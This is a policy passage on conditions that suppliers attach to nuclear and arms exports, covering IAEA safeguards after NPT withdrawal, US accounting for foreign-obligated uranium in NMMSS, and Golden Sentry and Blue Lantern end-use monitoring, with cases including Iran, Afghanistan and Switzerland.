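Suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the recipient will not enrich uranium above 20 per cent and, as far as practicable, design the enrichment plant so that it cannot exceed that level. They should avoid handing over the knowledge needed to copy the plant, since a recipient that can rebuild it could leave the limit out.

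### Comprehensive and item-specific agreements

Whether IAEA safeguards outlast NPT membership depends mostly on which kind of agreement a country has. The older model, INFCIRC/66, dates from the 1960s and applies to listed facilities, equipment and material. After the NPT entered into force in 1970, the IAEA developed a second model, INFCIRC/153, for comprehensive agreements with the treaty's members.

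| | Comprehensive agreement | Item-specific agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Usual reason for it | NPT membership | A particular supply |
| Coverage | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Listed items, and later generations of material produced with them |
| Forbidden use | Nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives | Any military purpose |
| Duration | While the state is an NPT member | Since 1973, linked to use of the items, with continuing duties on material |
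| After NPT exit | Ends | Continues, or revives if suspended |

A state can also put a plant it built itself under an item-specific agreement, though these agreements usually cover something another country supplied. The supplier is often a party too, so the recipient makes its commitments to both the supplier and the IAEA.

For older supply contracts, the NSG guidelines refer to an IAEA paper, GOV/1621, for the duration and coverage of safeguards. The rule comes from a 1973 decision by the IAEA's Board of Governors, described in the IAEA's 1989 study. To make agreements more uniform, the Board decided that their duration should depend on how long the recipient actually uses the supplied items, and that rights and duties on nuclear material should continue until the IAEA ends safeguards on that material.

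The distinction between items and material matters when a reactor reaches the end of its life. If a country shuts down a supplied reactor after thirty years and lets the agreement run out, the plutonium in the spent fuel remains under safeguards, and the holder cannot end that duty by declaring that the plutonium no longer matters. The Board could set this standard for agreements that came to it for approval, but it could not change earlier ones. A supplier relying on an agreement from the 1960s has to check its terms.

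#### Suspension and revival

When a country with an item-specific safeguards agreement joins the NPT, its comprehensive agreement suspends the older one so that the same reactor isn't under two sets of safeguards, as happened in North Korea. Carlson argues that if the comprehensive agreement ends, safeguards under the older one should apply again without a new signature.

Reviving a suspended safeguards agreement is only possible if the country had one before its comprehensive agreement. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, the comprehensive agreements that Middle Eastern states had concluded by then followed the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* except on privileges, finance, entry into force and the suspension of earlier agreements. The suspension clause varied because some countries had no earlier agreement to suspend. A country that acquired its first reactor after joining the NPT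 is likely to be in that position. If it left the treaty, its comprehensive agreement would end and there would be no earlier agreement to revive.

### Signing the back-up agreement in advance

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, proposed a way to close this gap. Suppliers would require the recipient to conclude an item-specific safeguards agreement at the time of supply, alongside its comprehensive one. The item-specific agreement would stay suspended while the comprehensive one was in force and would apply automatically if the recipient left the NPT.

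The proposal resembles the NSG's fall-back assurance, but the recipient consents before it has any reason to refuse. Under the assurance, the state has only promised its supplier that it will negotiate and sign an agreement later. If it breaks that promise, it is up to the supplier to complain, and the supplier may have commercial or political reasons to keep quiet. With a dormant agreement already in place, the IAEA could ask to inspect the supplied items the day after the withdrawal took effect. Refusing would breach an agreement with the IAEA, whose Board could formally find the state in non-compliance.

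The additional agreement would add little burden in ordinary times, since it requires no extra inspections while suspended. Suppliers have still not made it a general condition. The published guidelines do not explain why, but some obstacles are clear from how the group works. Any change needs unanimous consent, so one government can block it. Most participants are also large importers of nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as everyone else, so they would be imposing the agreement on themselves. Governments outside the group already object that suppliers impose requirements without consulting them. The guidelines let any supplier add its own conditions, but a supplier that did so alone would risk losing the sale.

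A treaty member in good standing might also resent an agreement that deals only with its departure, and some governments may worry that planning for withdrawal makes it look normal. These political objections are more persuasive when the supplier is providing fuel for an ordinary power reactor than when it is providing an enrichment plant. Suppliers of enrichment technology already insist on safeguards in perpetuity, and a dormant agreement would be a simple way to give that demand some practical effect.

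Goldschmidt's proposal would make it legally clear that a state still had duties after withdrawing from the NPT, so the IAEA and other governments would not have to spend the first months arguing about whether any remained. It could not make the state admit inspectors, and a state prepared to leave the NPT may also be prepared to ignore a revived agreement.

### What suppliers can do about a breach

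The guidelines offer suppliers few remedies, most of which concern future trade. If a supplier believes a recipient has broken its assurances, the suppliers should consult promptly and consider suspending transfers of listed items in the meantime. They may then agree on a response, such as ending nuclear supply. If the IAEA's Board finds non-compliance, or decides that a state's actions have prevented the agency from doing its work, the group should hold an extraordinary meeting within a month.

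The examples of a breach include the "illegal termination" of IAEA safeguards, but a state that gave proper notice of withdrawal from the NPT could argue that its safeguards agreement had ended lawfully. The rule about preventing the IAEA's work would be harder to avoid because it applies whether or not the exit was legal. Even then, each supplier government decides for itself whether to stop exports. The take-back assurance is the only part of this procedure that deals with what the recipient already has.

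### Promises under pressure

India's nuclear explosion in 1974 exposed a problem with the wording of peaceful-use promises. The NSG's history says the event, which it does not attribute to India by name, showed that a state could misuse technology it had received for peaceful purposes. Under item-specific agreements of the time, the basic promise was not to use listed items to further any military purpose, so a government that called its explosion peaceful could argue that it had kept its promise. In February 1975 the IAEA's director general told the Board that the promise ruled out nuclear explosive devices of any kind. Many later agreements made this explicit, including North Korea's of 1977. The wording of a condition that lasts for decades has to cover uses and excuses that its drafters may not have thought of, because any ambiguity lasts as long as the condition.

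Israel's item-specific agreement shows that such safeguards can last for decades while covering very little. It came into force in 1975. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, it then applied to a 5-megawatt research reactor and a quantity of American heavy water. It did not apply to Israel's other reactor, a 26-megawatt heavy-water plant at the Negev Nuclear Research Centre. Carlson still counted Israel among the countries with an item-specific agreement in force more than thirty years later. The agreement may well have secured the items it listed, but it did not allow the IAEA to monitor the larger reactor.

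The revived duty on North Korea's Soviet-supplied reactor has had no practical effect. The fall-back assurances came too late to help, since the NSG adopted them two years after North Korea completed its exit. Suppliers also have little left to threaten it with, because United Nations Security Council resolutions already prohibit supplying North Korea with any item on the NSG's lists. It would therefore lose no nuclear trade by breaching the 1977 promise again. A dormant agreement is more likely to influence a state that leaves the NPT but still wants to buy from abroad.

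Iran could be the next case. Business Today reported that its parliament had a bill before it to withdraw from the NPT. Iran's comprehensive agreement, reproduced by IAEA (1974), has been in force since 15 May 1974 and follows the standard text, so it would end if Iran left the treaty. But some duties on supplied items might remain. By 1989 Iran had concluded an agreement for Argentina to supply fuel enriched to about 20 per cent for the research reactor in Tehran. The IAEA classes project agreements of this type as item-specific. If this one follows the 1973 standard, safeguards on the Argentine fuel, and on any plutonium produced in it, should continue or revive after a withdrawal.

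Russia later completed a power reactor at Bushehr. As an NSG participant, Russia should have obtained the fall-back assurances for any fuel exports it has authorised since that requirement took effect, and it could ask for them again before each new shipment. Iran would have a reason to give them for as long as it wanted the fuel. But most of the uranium that Iran has enriched in its own plants did not come from Argentine or Russian supplies, so neither the Argentine agreement nor assurances to Russia would cover it.

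## Accounting for nuclear material by supplier conditions

Governments attach their conditions to a recorded quantity of uranium, because processing plants mix uranium from many suppliers and afterwards nobody can tell which atoms came from which country. A country that receives 100 kilograms from Australia must keep 100 kilograms of equivalent material, though not necessarily the same uranium, under Australian conditions, less whatever it consumes or passes on with consent. Computer chips, by contrast, can carry serial numbers, so a registry could tie a condition to a particular chip.

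Material under such conditions is "obligated" to the supplier, and all other material is "unobligated". The United States records both in the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a database run by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Material* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 420 companies and government sites submitted data to NMMSS, which cost about $4 million a year to run. The database covered 17 materials but tracked foreign obligations on only six: natural, enriched and depleted uranium, uranium-233, plutonium and thorium. Most of the obligated material in the United States is privately held, largely as reactor fuel and spent fuel, according to *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*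 by Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree.

An obligation is different from a country of origin. Until October 2003, American companies had to report uranium mined abroad. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed this requirement in *Source Material Reporting Under International Agreements* (2003) because the cooperation agreements required the government to account for a different range of material. Uranium from Namibia or Uzbekistan, for example, was foreign but unobligated in 2016, since neither country had a cooperation agreement with the United States. American uranium could become obligated without leaving the country if a plant using foreign technology enriched it.

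### How one batch gathers obligations

A conversion plant turns mined uranium into a compound suitable for enrichment, and after enrichment a fabrication plant makes it into reactor fuel. Each country that supplies the uranium or the technology for a plant may add its own obligation.

GAO gives an example of a batch of nuclear material that passes through four suppliers. NMMSS tracks obligations only while material is in the United States, so the last column below shows the code that would apply if the batch arrived there after each stage. The codes come from an edition of NRC's *Foreign Obligation Codes* that predates Britain's departure from Euratom.

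| Stage | Source of the new obligation | Obligations carried | Code on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Australian uranium | Australia | 31 |
| Conversion | Canadian technology | Australia, Canada | 87 |
| Enrichment | European technology | Australia, Canada, Euratom | 88 |
| Fabrication | Japanese technology | Australia, Canada, Euratom, Japan | No exact match |

Later obligations do not replace earlier ones, so the holder must meet the conditions of all four suppliers. If two of them have a right to approve reprocessing, the holder needs both approvals.

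The list has 40 codes, 28 of them for combinations of obligations, but none is for exactly the four in the last row. The nearest, code 77, adds an obligation from a centrifuge enrichment plant in New Mexico that uses foreign technology. Companies have to track each type separately, which is one reason American power companies often ask for unobligated fuel or fuel with obligations to only a few countries.

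### Equivalence and proportionality

Under the principle of equivalence, a holder may substitute one quantity of material for another only if the two are alike. *Process for Obligation Exchanges/Swapping*, a training presentation on NMMSS by Hembree and Beacom, says they must have the same quantity, isotopic composition and chemical form. The holder must also be able to link its obligations to physical batches. Without the equivalence rule, a holder could move an obligation from a tonne of enriched uranium to a tonne of natural uranium and free the more useful material from its conditions.

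Regulators sort material into broad categories. *Meeting with NMMSS Users Community to Discuss Foreign Obligation Reporting Requirements* (Shoemaker, 2022) lists four for enriched uranium, with boundaries at 5, 20 and 80 per cent uranium-235. A company needs government approval to reassign an obligation from material below 5 per cent to material between 5 and 20 per cent.

This became a nuisance when companies began planning new fuels enriched to just above 5 per cent. They asked the NRC to move the lowest category boundary to 10 per cent. The NRC and other agencies preferred to keep the existing categories and proposed that each affected fuel plant get one advance approval for the exchanges it would need.

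Under the proportionality rule, when a plant or reactor processes mixed material, the products and leftovers carry obligations in the same proportions as the material that went in. Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent takes about 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves about 8.2 kilograms of depleted uranium, if the depleted uranium still contains 0.25 per cent uranium-235. If half the natural uranium was obligated to Australia, so are half the enriched product and half the depleted uranium.

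The same rule applies to plutonium. Suppose an American reactor takes 20 tonnes of fresh fuel, all at the same enrichment. Half is obligated to Australia and Euratom, 30 per cent to Canada and Euratom, and the remaining 20 per cent is unobligated. In a typical modern reactor, about 5 per cent of the uranium eventually splits into other elements and about 1 per cent ends up as plutonium. With those round figures, the accounts look like this:

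| Obligation (code) | Uranium in fresh fuel, kg | Uranium in spent fuel, kg | Plutonium in spent fuel, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Euratom (91) | 10,000 | 9,400 | 100 |
| Canada and Euratom (92) | 6,000 | 5,640 | 60 |
| None | 4,000 | 3,760 | 40 |
| Total | 20,000 | 18,800 | 200 |

The fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium. Australia's conditions apply to 100 kilograms of it, Canada's to 60 and Euratom's to 160. These add up to 320 kilograms because some of the plutonium is obligated to two suppliers at once. If another country had supplied the reactor under conditions that covered the reactor's products, all 200 kilograms would also be obligated to that country.

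Proportionality prevents the holder from choosing which uranium counts as the source of the plutonium. Otherwise, the holder would assign all 200 kilograms to the unobligated fuel, and the suppliers' conditions would cover only the spent uranium. The split is a convention, but it is workable because uranium and plutonium can be measured. Dividing an AI model among the suppliers of the chips that trained it would be much harder.

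In May 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) published a notice about the retransfer of 186 spent fuel assemblies from OPAL, a research reactor near Sydney. The assemblies contained about 425 kilograms of uranium and 4.0 kilograms of plutonium obligated to the United States. The United States had never supplied this plutonium, which formed when the fuel was irradiated in Australia.

### How an obligation ends

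Most obligations on uranium-235 end when its atoms split, because no nuclear material is left for them to apply to. Operators report this loss as "burnup", and in the example above it removes about 1,000 kilograms from the accounts. The obligations continue on the remaining uranium and on the new plutonium, so running a reactor reduces the quantity under a supplier's conditions but can make what is left more sensitive.

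Mixing alone does not end an obligation. If a plant blends one kilogram of obligated uranium with 99 kilograms of similar unobligated uranium, one per cent of the blend remains obligated. Under the British and Russian agreements, dilution ends the obligation only if it makes the material unusable for nuclear purposes or practically irrecoverable.

When a holder transfers material with the supplier's consent, the obligation leaves the holder's account, but the new holder normally takes the material under the supplier's conditions. The OPAL fuel needed American approval for this reason. If a cooperation agreement expires but its conditions survive, the obligations stay in the accounts.

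### Exchanging obligations without moving material

Because an obligation attaches to a quantity, two facilities can trade obligations while their uranium stays where it is. In an example from Hembree and Beacom, one facility transfers to another the Australian obligations on 500 kilograms of uranium and the Canadian obligations on 75 kilograms, all enriched to 4 per cent. The first facility reports the exchange to NMMSS with an "X" code and the second accepts it with a "Y" code.

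The second facility must already hold at least 575 kilograms of unobligated uranium of the same type, and 575 kilograms of it becomes obligated. The first facility now has 575 kilograms free of Australian and Canadian conditions. Each facility has as much uranium as before, and the American totals under each country's conditions have not changed.

These exchanges are routine in the nuclear fuel industry. Power companies may order fuel years ahead and specify which obligations it can carry, and a supplier sometimes has to deliver before uranium with the right obligations arrives. Exchanges also avoid the cost and risk of moving radioactive material. One company told GAO that it could not operate without these exchanges.

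An exchange of obligations with a facility abroad needs approval from the NRC or the Department of Energy, and all the parties must agree. Regulators generally approve it if they would have allowed a physical shipment. Without this test, a company could get around a limit on retransfer by moving the obligation on paper and keeping the uranium.

An exchange within one country can make uranium that physically came from Australia available for military use, provided that an equal amount of similar uranium takes on Australia's conditions. This leaves a supplier no worse off if it only wants a fixed quantity kept out of weapons programmes, but one that wants to give such programmes no help has more reason to object, because the exchange can put unobligated uranium where a programme needs it. Foreign uranium helps even without an exchange, since a country that uses imports in its power reactors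 can save its own uranium for weapons.

### What the 2016 audit found

Members of Congress asked GAO to examine how often these exchanges happened and whether the records were reliable. The auditors analysed NMMSS data from October 2003, when the system began accounting for obligations, to November 2015. They interviewed the eight commercial licensees and two Department of Energy sites that had exchanged obligations, and visited an enrichment plant and a fuel fabrication plant. They compared the two reports the facilities filed for each exchange.

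There were 817 recorded exchanges of obligations. Commercial licensees carried out 802, Department of Energy contractors 14, and a licensee that did both commercial and government work the remaining one. About 92 per cent involved obligations to Australia or Canada. Almost all concerned natural or low-enriched uranium, and only two plutonium. The annual number peaked at 107 in 2007 and fell steadily after 2011. The true total was higher, because companies did not have to report exchanges between customer accounts at the same facility. One licensee said these happened frequently.

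Thirteen of the government exchanges helped empty a vault at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. Contractors moved the obligations on its uranium to material at other sites, which left the uranium unobligated and easier to relocate.

The records were mostly accurate, and nearly all the paired reports matched. In five exchanges the two facilities gave different dates, and in two the uranium was slightly above the 5 per cent limit, probably because of rounding.

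#### Negative balances

GAO's auditors were more concerned about facilities that passed on obligations they did not yet have. If an enrichment plant delivers 100 kilograms of Canadian-obligated uranium in March but receives none until June, its Canadian balance is minus 100 kilograms in the meantime. The auditors compared this to writing a cheque before the money is in the account.

Seventeen of the 169 American facilities with obligated material had negative balances between their regular reconciliations with NMMSS. The Department of Energy attributed six cases to business practice and eleven to reporting delays, since shippers had to report within one working day and receivers had ten days. But one of those eleven facilities had a negative balance for 18 months, from February 2006 to August 2007, because it had assigned too many obligations to its shipments. Three reconciliations passed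 before it corrected the balance through an exchange.

The department said that it had since added automatic checks and that no negative balance had lasted past reconciliation since 2010. GAO could not confirm this because some database entries included later revisions, so the auditors could not reconstruct earlier years' balances. That is a serious weakness in a system meant to demonstrate compliance over decades, because a supplier may need to know what the accounts showed before a dispute began.

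The rules did not say when a facility could carry a negative balance or for how long. NMMSS also had no alarm to warn officials that unobligated low-enriched uranium was running short. The Department of Energy said it would use uranium from its national security stock if a facility could not cover a shortfall, so a commercial bookkeeping problem could have used up material reserved for the weapons programme.

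#### Changes since the audit

GAO has closed both of its recommendations as implemented. According to GAO's page on the audit, NNSA created a report in September 2017 that shows each facility's obligation balances, and staff use it every month. The NRC told facilities in 2018, and again in revised instructions in 2020, to take special care to avoid negative balances. NMMSS staff cannot complete a facility's reconciliation until its obligations balance. NNSA also planned to finish a handbook on obligation accounting in 2020.

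GAO accepted the monthly report as the early warning it had asked for. The report should help staff notice a shortage, but it is weaker than an automatic alert because it depends on someone reading it and acting.

Rubenstone and colleagues describe an ageing system. Its developers have not rebuilt the underlying platform for some time, and analysts still have to retype some reports from government sites. Many experienced nuclear accountants are also retiring, according to Rubenstone and colleagues. Tracking conditions meant to last for decades requires people who can still interpret old entries, and Rubenstone and colleagues want the sites to record that knowledge before it is lost.

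### The shortage of unobligated uranium for weapons

The United States needs unobligated uranium to maintain its nuclear weapons. The weapons contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases their power. About 5.5 per cent of tritium decays each year, so a supply would shrink by more than two-fifths in ten years. The United States makes more by placing rods that contain lithium in Watts Bar 1, a commercial power reactor in Tennessee run by the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority.

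None of the reactor's uranium goes into a weapon, but the cooperation agreements prohibit any military use of obligated material, and the Department of Energy requires all the fuel loaded for tritium production to be unobligated. The department's *Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) Users Guide* (2022) also prohibits the use of foreign-obligated material, in its section on transfers to the Department of Defense.

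The United States could easily comply with this while it had its own enrichment industry. In May 2013 the American company USEC stopped enriching uranium at Paducah in Kentucky, which had been the last source of unobligated low-enriched uranium. When GAO reported in 2016, the only enrichment plant operating in the country was in New Mexico. It belongs to Urenco, a European consortium, and uses foreign technology, so all its enriched uranium is obligated and the United States could not use it to make tritium for its weapons.

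The government responded by conserving its unobligated uranium. In 2014 and 2015, three commercial fuel suppliers each carried out an exchange that preserved some for Watts Bar, and officials expected one or two more exchanges a year. The government also planned to dilute highly enriched uranium from dismantled weapons to make more reactor fuel. In 2014, NNSA had expected its supply to last through 2027. By October 2015, the department had identified measures that moved the date to between 2038 and 2041.

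Those forecasts are more than a decade old, and demand for the same material has changed. Rubenstone and colleagues, writing in or after 2024, report interest in using the government's highly enriched uranium to make fuel for advanced commercial reactors. Any uranium the government allocates to those reactors is no longer available for tritium. Exchanges can't solve a lasting shortage, because they move obligations between facilities without adding unobligated uranium.

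The tritium case is good evidence that item-based conditions can restrict a powerful recipient. The United States accepted cost and inconvenience in its weapons programme to comply with them, even though no supplier could have forced it to. But it had strong reasons to comply. It imported most of the uranium for its power reactors (only 6 per cent of deliveries in 2015 came from American mines), and it expects other countries to respect its own conditions. The United States also decided for itself what the conditions required. GAO describes the ban on obligated fuel as based on both law and policy, so a later administration might adopt a looser interpretation without admitting a breach.

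### What a supplier can learn from the accounts

Suppliers see much less than NMMSS staff do. The United States sends its partners annual reports on their obligated material, but the arrangements with Australia, Canada and Euratom require only national totals. Australia can therefore learn how much Australian-obligated uranium is in the United States, but not which plants hold it. Most reports also do not show how many exchanges took place.

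The supplier can compare the totals with its own export records, which should reveal a shipment that the recipient failed to enter. This comparison is less useful for tracking material after delivery, because the supplier relies on the holder's figures for the uranium its reactors consumed, the plutonium they produced and the material its plants lost. A holder that overstated its losses could reduce its recorded obligations without creating an obvious discrepancy for the supplier to find.

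International inspectors check these figures only to a limited extent in the United States. Rubenstone and colleagues report that the IAEA applies limited safeguards at four commercial sites and full safeguards at one government facility. In a country with comprehensive safeguards, inspectors can check far more of the material. Even there, they could not tell from a sample of uranium which supplier's conditions applied, because an exchange changes the accounts but not the material.

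Suppliers can ask for better reporting before they deliver anything. Australia's nuclear cooperation agreement with India entered into force in 2015, but commercial uranium exports did not follow. *Securing N-Fuel Amid the India-Australia Annual Summit*, from the Indian think tank CAPSS, attributes the delay to the lack of an administrative arrangement, the document that sets out how the recipient will track and report Australian-obligated material. These arrangements are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much a supplier will be able to see.

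If a holder stops reporting, the supplier still has the last balance that both sides accepted. That balance may stay roughly accurate for many years for spent fuel in storage. It becomes outdated much sooner for fuel in use, because most American reactors refuel about every 18 months and each cycle consumes uranium and produces plutonium. The supplier could use the old balance to show what material the holder had to account for on a certain date, but would need inspectors or intelligence to find out where the material is now.

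## Transfer consent and end-use checks for exported weapons

The United States requires every government that buys its weapons to promise to use them only for agreed purposes, keep them secure, and not pass them on without American consent. It relies on serial numbers to check these promises. A missile has a serial number, unlike a quantity of uranium, so an inspector can check that the buyer still has the one it received.

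### From eligibility to delivery

The Arms Export Control Act requires these promises. The U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* bars the US government from selling or leasing a weapon until the buyer has agreed to them and the president has found that the sale will strengthen American security and promote world peace. The buyer must protect the weapon about as well as the United States would.

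The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon office that manages these sales, writes the promises into a contract with the buyer's government. DSCA's *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* allow the buyer to use the weapons for internal security, legitimate self-defence and a few other purposes, including any specified in a defence agreement with the United States. The buyer needs consent to modify or copy a weapon or to pass on a copy. It must also allow inspections and physical inventories on request and show American officials its records.

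None of these promises has an end date. Only the duty to protect classified information has a stated duration, and that duty lasts as long as the United States keeps the information classified. Either side can cancel the sale before delivery, but the terms give the buyer no way to cancel its promises afterwards. The buyer normally owns the weapons once they leave the manufacturer's loading facility, so the conditions restrict what it may do with its own property.

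The promises do not depend on an alliance either. If a buyer left NATO, it could no longer cite that treaty to justify using the weapons. It could still use them in self-defence and would still need American consent to sell them.

DSCA's terms are weaker than those of nuclear agreements in two respects. They include no right to demand the weapons back after a breach, and the two governments agree to settle disputes by consultation and never take them to an international tribunal, so no third party can rule on what the buyer promised.

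### Asking permission to pass a weapon on

Suppose a government wants to give twenty American armoured vehicles to a neighbour. According to *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of DSCA's manual, the government must send the State Department a questionnaire stating how it acquired the vehicles, what they cost, why it no longer wants them and what the neighbour will do with them. It must also obtain the neighbour's written promises on use, security and further transfer, usually signed by the neighbour's foreign ministry. The State Department will not consider the request without these promises, which make the neighbour directly answerable to the United States even though it did not buy the vehicles from the United States.

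The president may consent only if the United States would itself transfer the vehicles to that country. Without this rule, a country that could not buy American weapons directly could get them through another country.

Congress can block larger transfers. The president must notify it of any transfer of major equipment that originally cost at least $14 million, or of other defence goods that cost at least $50 million. For NATO members and five other close partners, the thresholds are usually $25 million and $100 million. Consent takes effect after 30 days, or 15 for these partners, unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. DSCA's manual gives 30 days for every recipient, but the statute sets 15 days for these partners.

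The State Department can also consent to transfers in advance, for example when one European government buys weapons on behalf of a group of countries and distributes them later. DSCA's *Step-By-Step Process for Receiving a Blanket Retransfer Authorization* requires signed assurances from every country in the group, including those not yet buying anything. The department can then approve all the transfers at once. This resembles the long-term consent Japan obtained for reprocessing, but it applies only within a named group.

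### End-use certificates

Many arms exporters rely on an end-use certificate, in which the recipient states who will use the weapons, for what, and whether it may transfer them. The certificate usually also identifies the goods, the quantity and the contract. An official of the defence ministry or armed forces normally signs for a government buyer. If the buyer is a company, the exporter may want signatures from both the company and its government. For commercial exports of significant military equipment, the United States requires the foreign buyer and the end user to sign, and can require the foreign government to sign too.

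Exporters often check end-user certificates only before delivery, when they can still refuse a licence and an embassy can fairly easily find out whether the signature is genuine and the stated user exists. Checking after delivery requires staff who can travel to a military base and a right to enter it, and many certificates do not grant that right. The exporting government may also not want to discover that a good customer has broken its word. Some exporters, including Switzerland and Germany, now reserve the right to inspect certain weapons after delivery.

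Even without later checks, a certificate makes it harder for the recipient to claim it did not know about the restriction, and gives the exporter grounds to refuse the next licence if evidence of a transfer emerges. But the exporter has to learn of the transfer some other way, perhaps from a photograph of the weapon in another country's war.

### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to monitor American weapons after delivery. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2020), the Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme covers government sales and the State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial ones. The Commerce Department separately checks goods that also have civilian uses.

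Golden Sentry has two levels of monitoring, and American military staff at the embassy do most of the work:

| | Routine monitoring | Enhanced monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Most items | The most sensitive items |
| First check | No fixed inventory | By serial number, within 90 days of delivery |
| Later checks | Observations at least every quarter | A full inventory every year |
| Storage | Staff report problems they notice | Inspectors check security at each site |
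| Disposal | Documents may be enough | American staff must witness it |

Staff often make routine observations while visiting for other reasons, so they are more likely to notice obvious misuse than a few missing rifles. The current list of items under enhanced monitoring is not public. An older list from the National Law Review included night-vision devices, drones and anti-aircraft missiles that one person can carry.

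The buyer's government must admit Golden Sentry inspectors because it accepted the inspection clause in the sale. When DSCA sends a team from Washington to assess compliance, it gives 60 days' formal notice and agrees an itinerary with the host. A government with that much warning can tidy its storerooms and repair its fences, but it can't produce a missile it has already given away, so inventories by serial number are better evidence than inspections of storage conditions. If the host denies the team entry, the immediate consequence is an unfavourable report.

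The State Department can carry out Blue Lantern checks before it issues a licence, before shipment or after delivery. A commercial buyer has not signed the government sale terms, so inspectors depend more on its cooperation. The department's main sanction is to refuse future licences.

#### The 2026 changes

In February 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on arms transfers that called for clear criteria for enhanced monitoring. DSCA published the criteria in May in *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026). A general, admiral or senior civilian official must now endorse any recommendation from the armed services to put an item under enhanced monitoring. The criteria include whether losing the item would expose critical American technology or compromise encryption, and whether terrorists could easily carry and hide it.

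DSCA presents the update as strengthening the programme. The update could also reduce the number of weapons that inspectors count, because senior endorsement makes it harder to add an item to the list and the armed services must review each year whether existing items still qualify. A smaller list might still improve monitoring if staff used the time saved to complete overdue inventories.

The May update also describes how DSCA can move an item down to routine monitoring and remove the enhanced terms from existing sales, including sales whose accounts it has closed. Those terms evidently continue after a sale is complete, since DSCA would otherwise have no need to remove them. The supplier can relax such a condition on its own, but it would normally need the buyer's agreement to add one to weapons it has already delivered.

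### Counting weapons during a war

The Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that serial-number inventories had been overdue in June 2023 for about $1.0 billion of the $1.7 billion in American weapons under enhanced monitoring in Ukraine. The American embassy's monitoring office had too few people, and security rules limited where they could travel. The Pentagon also had no procedures for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, and it had weak controls on the accuracy of its inventory database.

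GAO also found in March 2024 that officials sometimes recorded weapons still in transit as delivered, weeks before they reached Ukraine. This error can make an end-use check appear overdue before anyone in Ukraine has the weapon.

The United States could not use the overdue inventories to show that Ukraine still had the weapons, even though Ukraine was a cooperative recipient that needed more deliveries. An overdue inventory does not mean that a weapon has gone missing, and the inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

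DSCA's *Conducting End Use Monitoring in a Hostile Environment* introduced procedures that became part of the agency's manual, which now lets a recipient report on its own weapons where Americans cannot go. An authorised American official must record every serial number before the weapons enter the war zone. The recipient then sends scans or written inventories, and the database labels these items "Observed by Partner Nation". This is a sensible compromise with an ally at war, but it leaves the supplier relying on the holder's figures, as in much nuclear accounting. It would be of little use if the holder became hostile.

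### What a violation costs the buyer

The president must promptly report to Congress any information that a serious violation may have occurred. A country that substantially breaks its promises loses American credit and loan guarantees for arms purchases. If it uses weapons for a forbidden purpose, it can also lose the right to buy them for cash and to receive those it has already ordered. This second penalty does not apply to unauthorised transfers or poor security.

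The president can declare a country ineligible, and Congress can do so by joint resolution. Unless Congress has passed such a resolution, the president can let cash sales continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security. The country becomes eligible again once the president finds that the violation has ended and accepts its assurances that it won't recur.

All these penalties concern future supplies, so they matter most to a country that depends on American ammunition and spare parts.

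### Iran's fighter jets

Iran received 79 American F-14 fighter jets before its 1979 revolution. A change of government does not normally end a state's agreements, so the new government inherited the shah's promises about the jets. But relations between the two countries collapsed, and the United States could no longer inspect them.

The United States also stopped supplying parts, which limited Iran's use of the aircraft whether or not Iran kept its legal promises. When Iraq invaded in 1980, Iran used its F-14s to defend itself. This was probably not a breach, because the Arms Export Control Act allows exported weapons to be used for self-defence. The shortage of parts still grounded aircraft, because worn-out components could not be replaced.

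Iran kept some of its F-14s flying by stripping parts from others, making parts itself and buying more through smugglers. The United States broke its own embargo in 1985 and 1986, when the Reagan administration secretly arranged for Iran to receive anti-tank missiles and spare parts for anti-aircraft missiles. The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, leaving a large stock of surplus parts that Iran could have used. The Pentagon stopped selling the parts in 2007, and Congress then banned such sales.

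Four decades after the revolution, Iran still had some F-14s in service. The embargo had reduced the number it could fly and made them expensive to maintain, a substantial effect for a measure that required no access to Iran. But the embargo could not force Iran to return the aircraft or to stop using the ones that still worked.

### Equipment left in Afghanistan

The Taliban captured American equipment in 2021 without having agreed to any conditions on it. The previous Afghan government had received the equipment as aid and had accepted conditions like those on sales. One can argue that these conditions bind the Afghan state whoever governs it, but the United States did not recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government and had closed its embassy in Kabul. It had no inspectors in the country and could not expect the Taliban to ask for consent before transferring the equipment.

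The Pentagon told Congress in 2022 that equipment worth about $7.1 billion remained in Afghanistan, including more than 300,000 weapons. The leverage gained by withdrawing support depended on the item. In early 2021 the American watchdog for Afghan reconstruction had warned that, without foreign contractors, none of the Afghan air force's aircraft types could stay combat-effective for more than a few months. American troops disabled dozens of aircraft at Kabul airport before they left, so the Taliban would have had to repair them before flying them.

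A rifle needs only ammunition and occasional repairs, which the Taliban could get without American help, and it is easy to smuggle across a border. The United States therefore had the least leverage over the weapons most likely to reach someone else, and it could no longer count them.

### Switzerland's refusals

Transfer consent worked as intended after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when Switzerland's partners wanted to send Ukraine Swiss-made equipment they had promised not to pass to countries at war. Switzerland cited its neutrality and refused to let Germany send ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft vehicles, according to iDNES.cz's *Švýcaři v referendu rozhodli o uvolnění pravidel pro vývoz zbraní*. Sega's *Швейцария ще изнася по-лесно оръжия* reports that it also turned down requests from Denmark and Spain.

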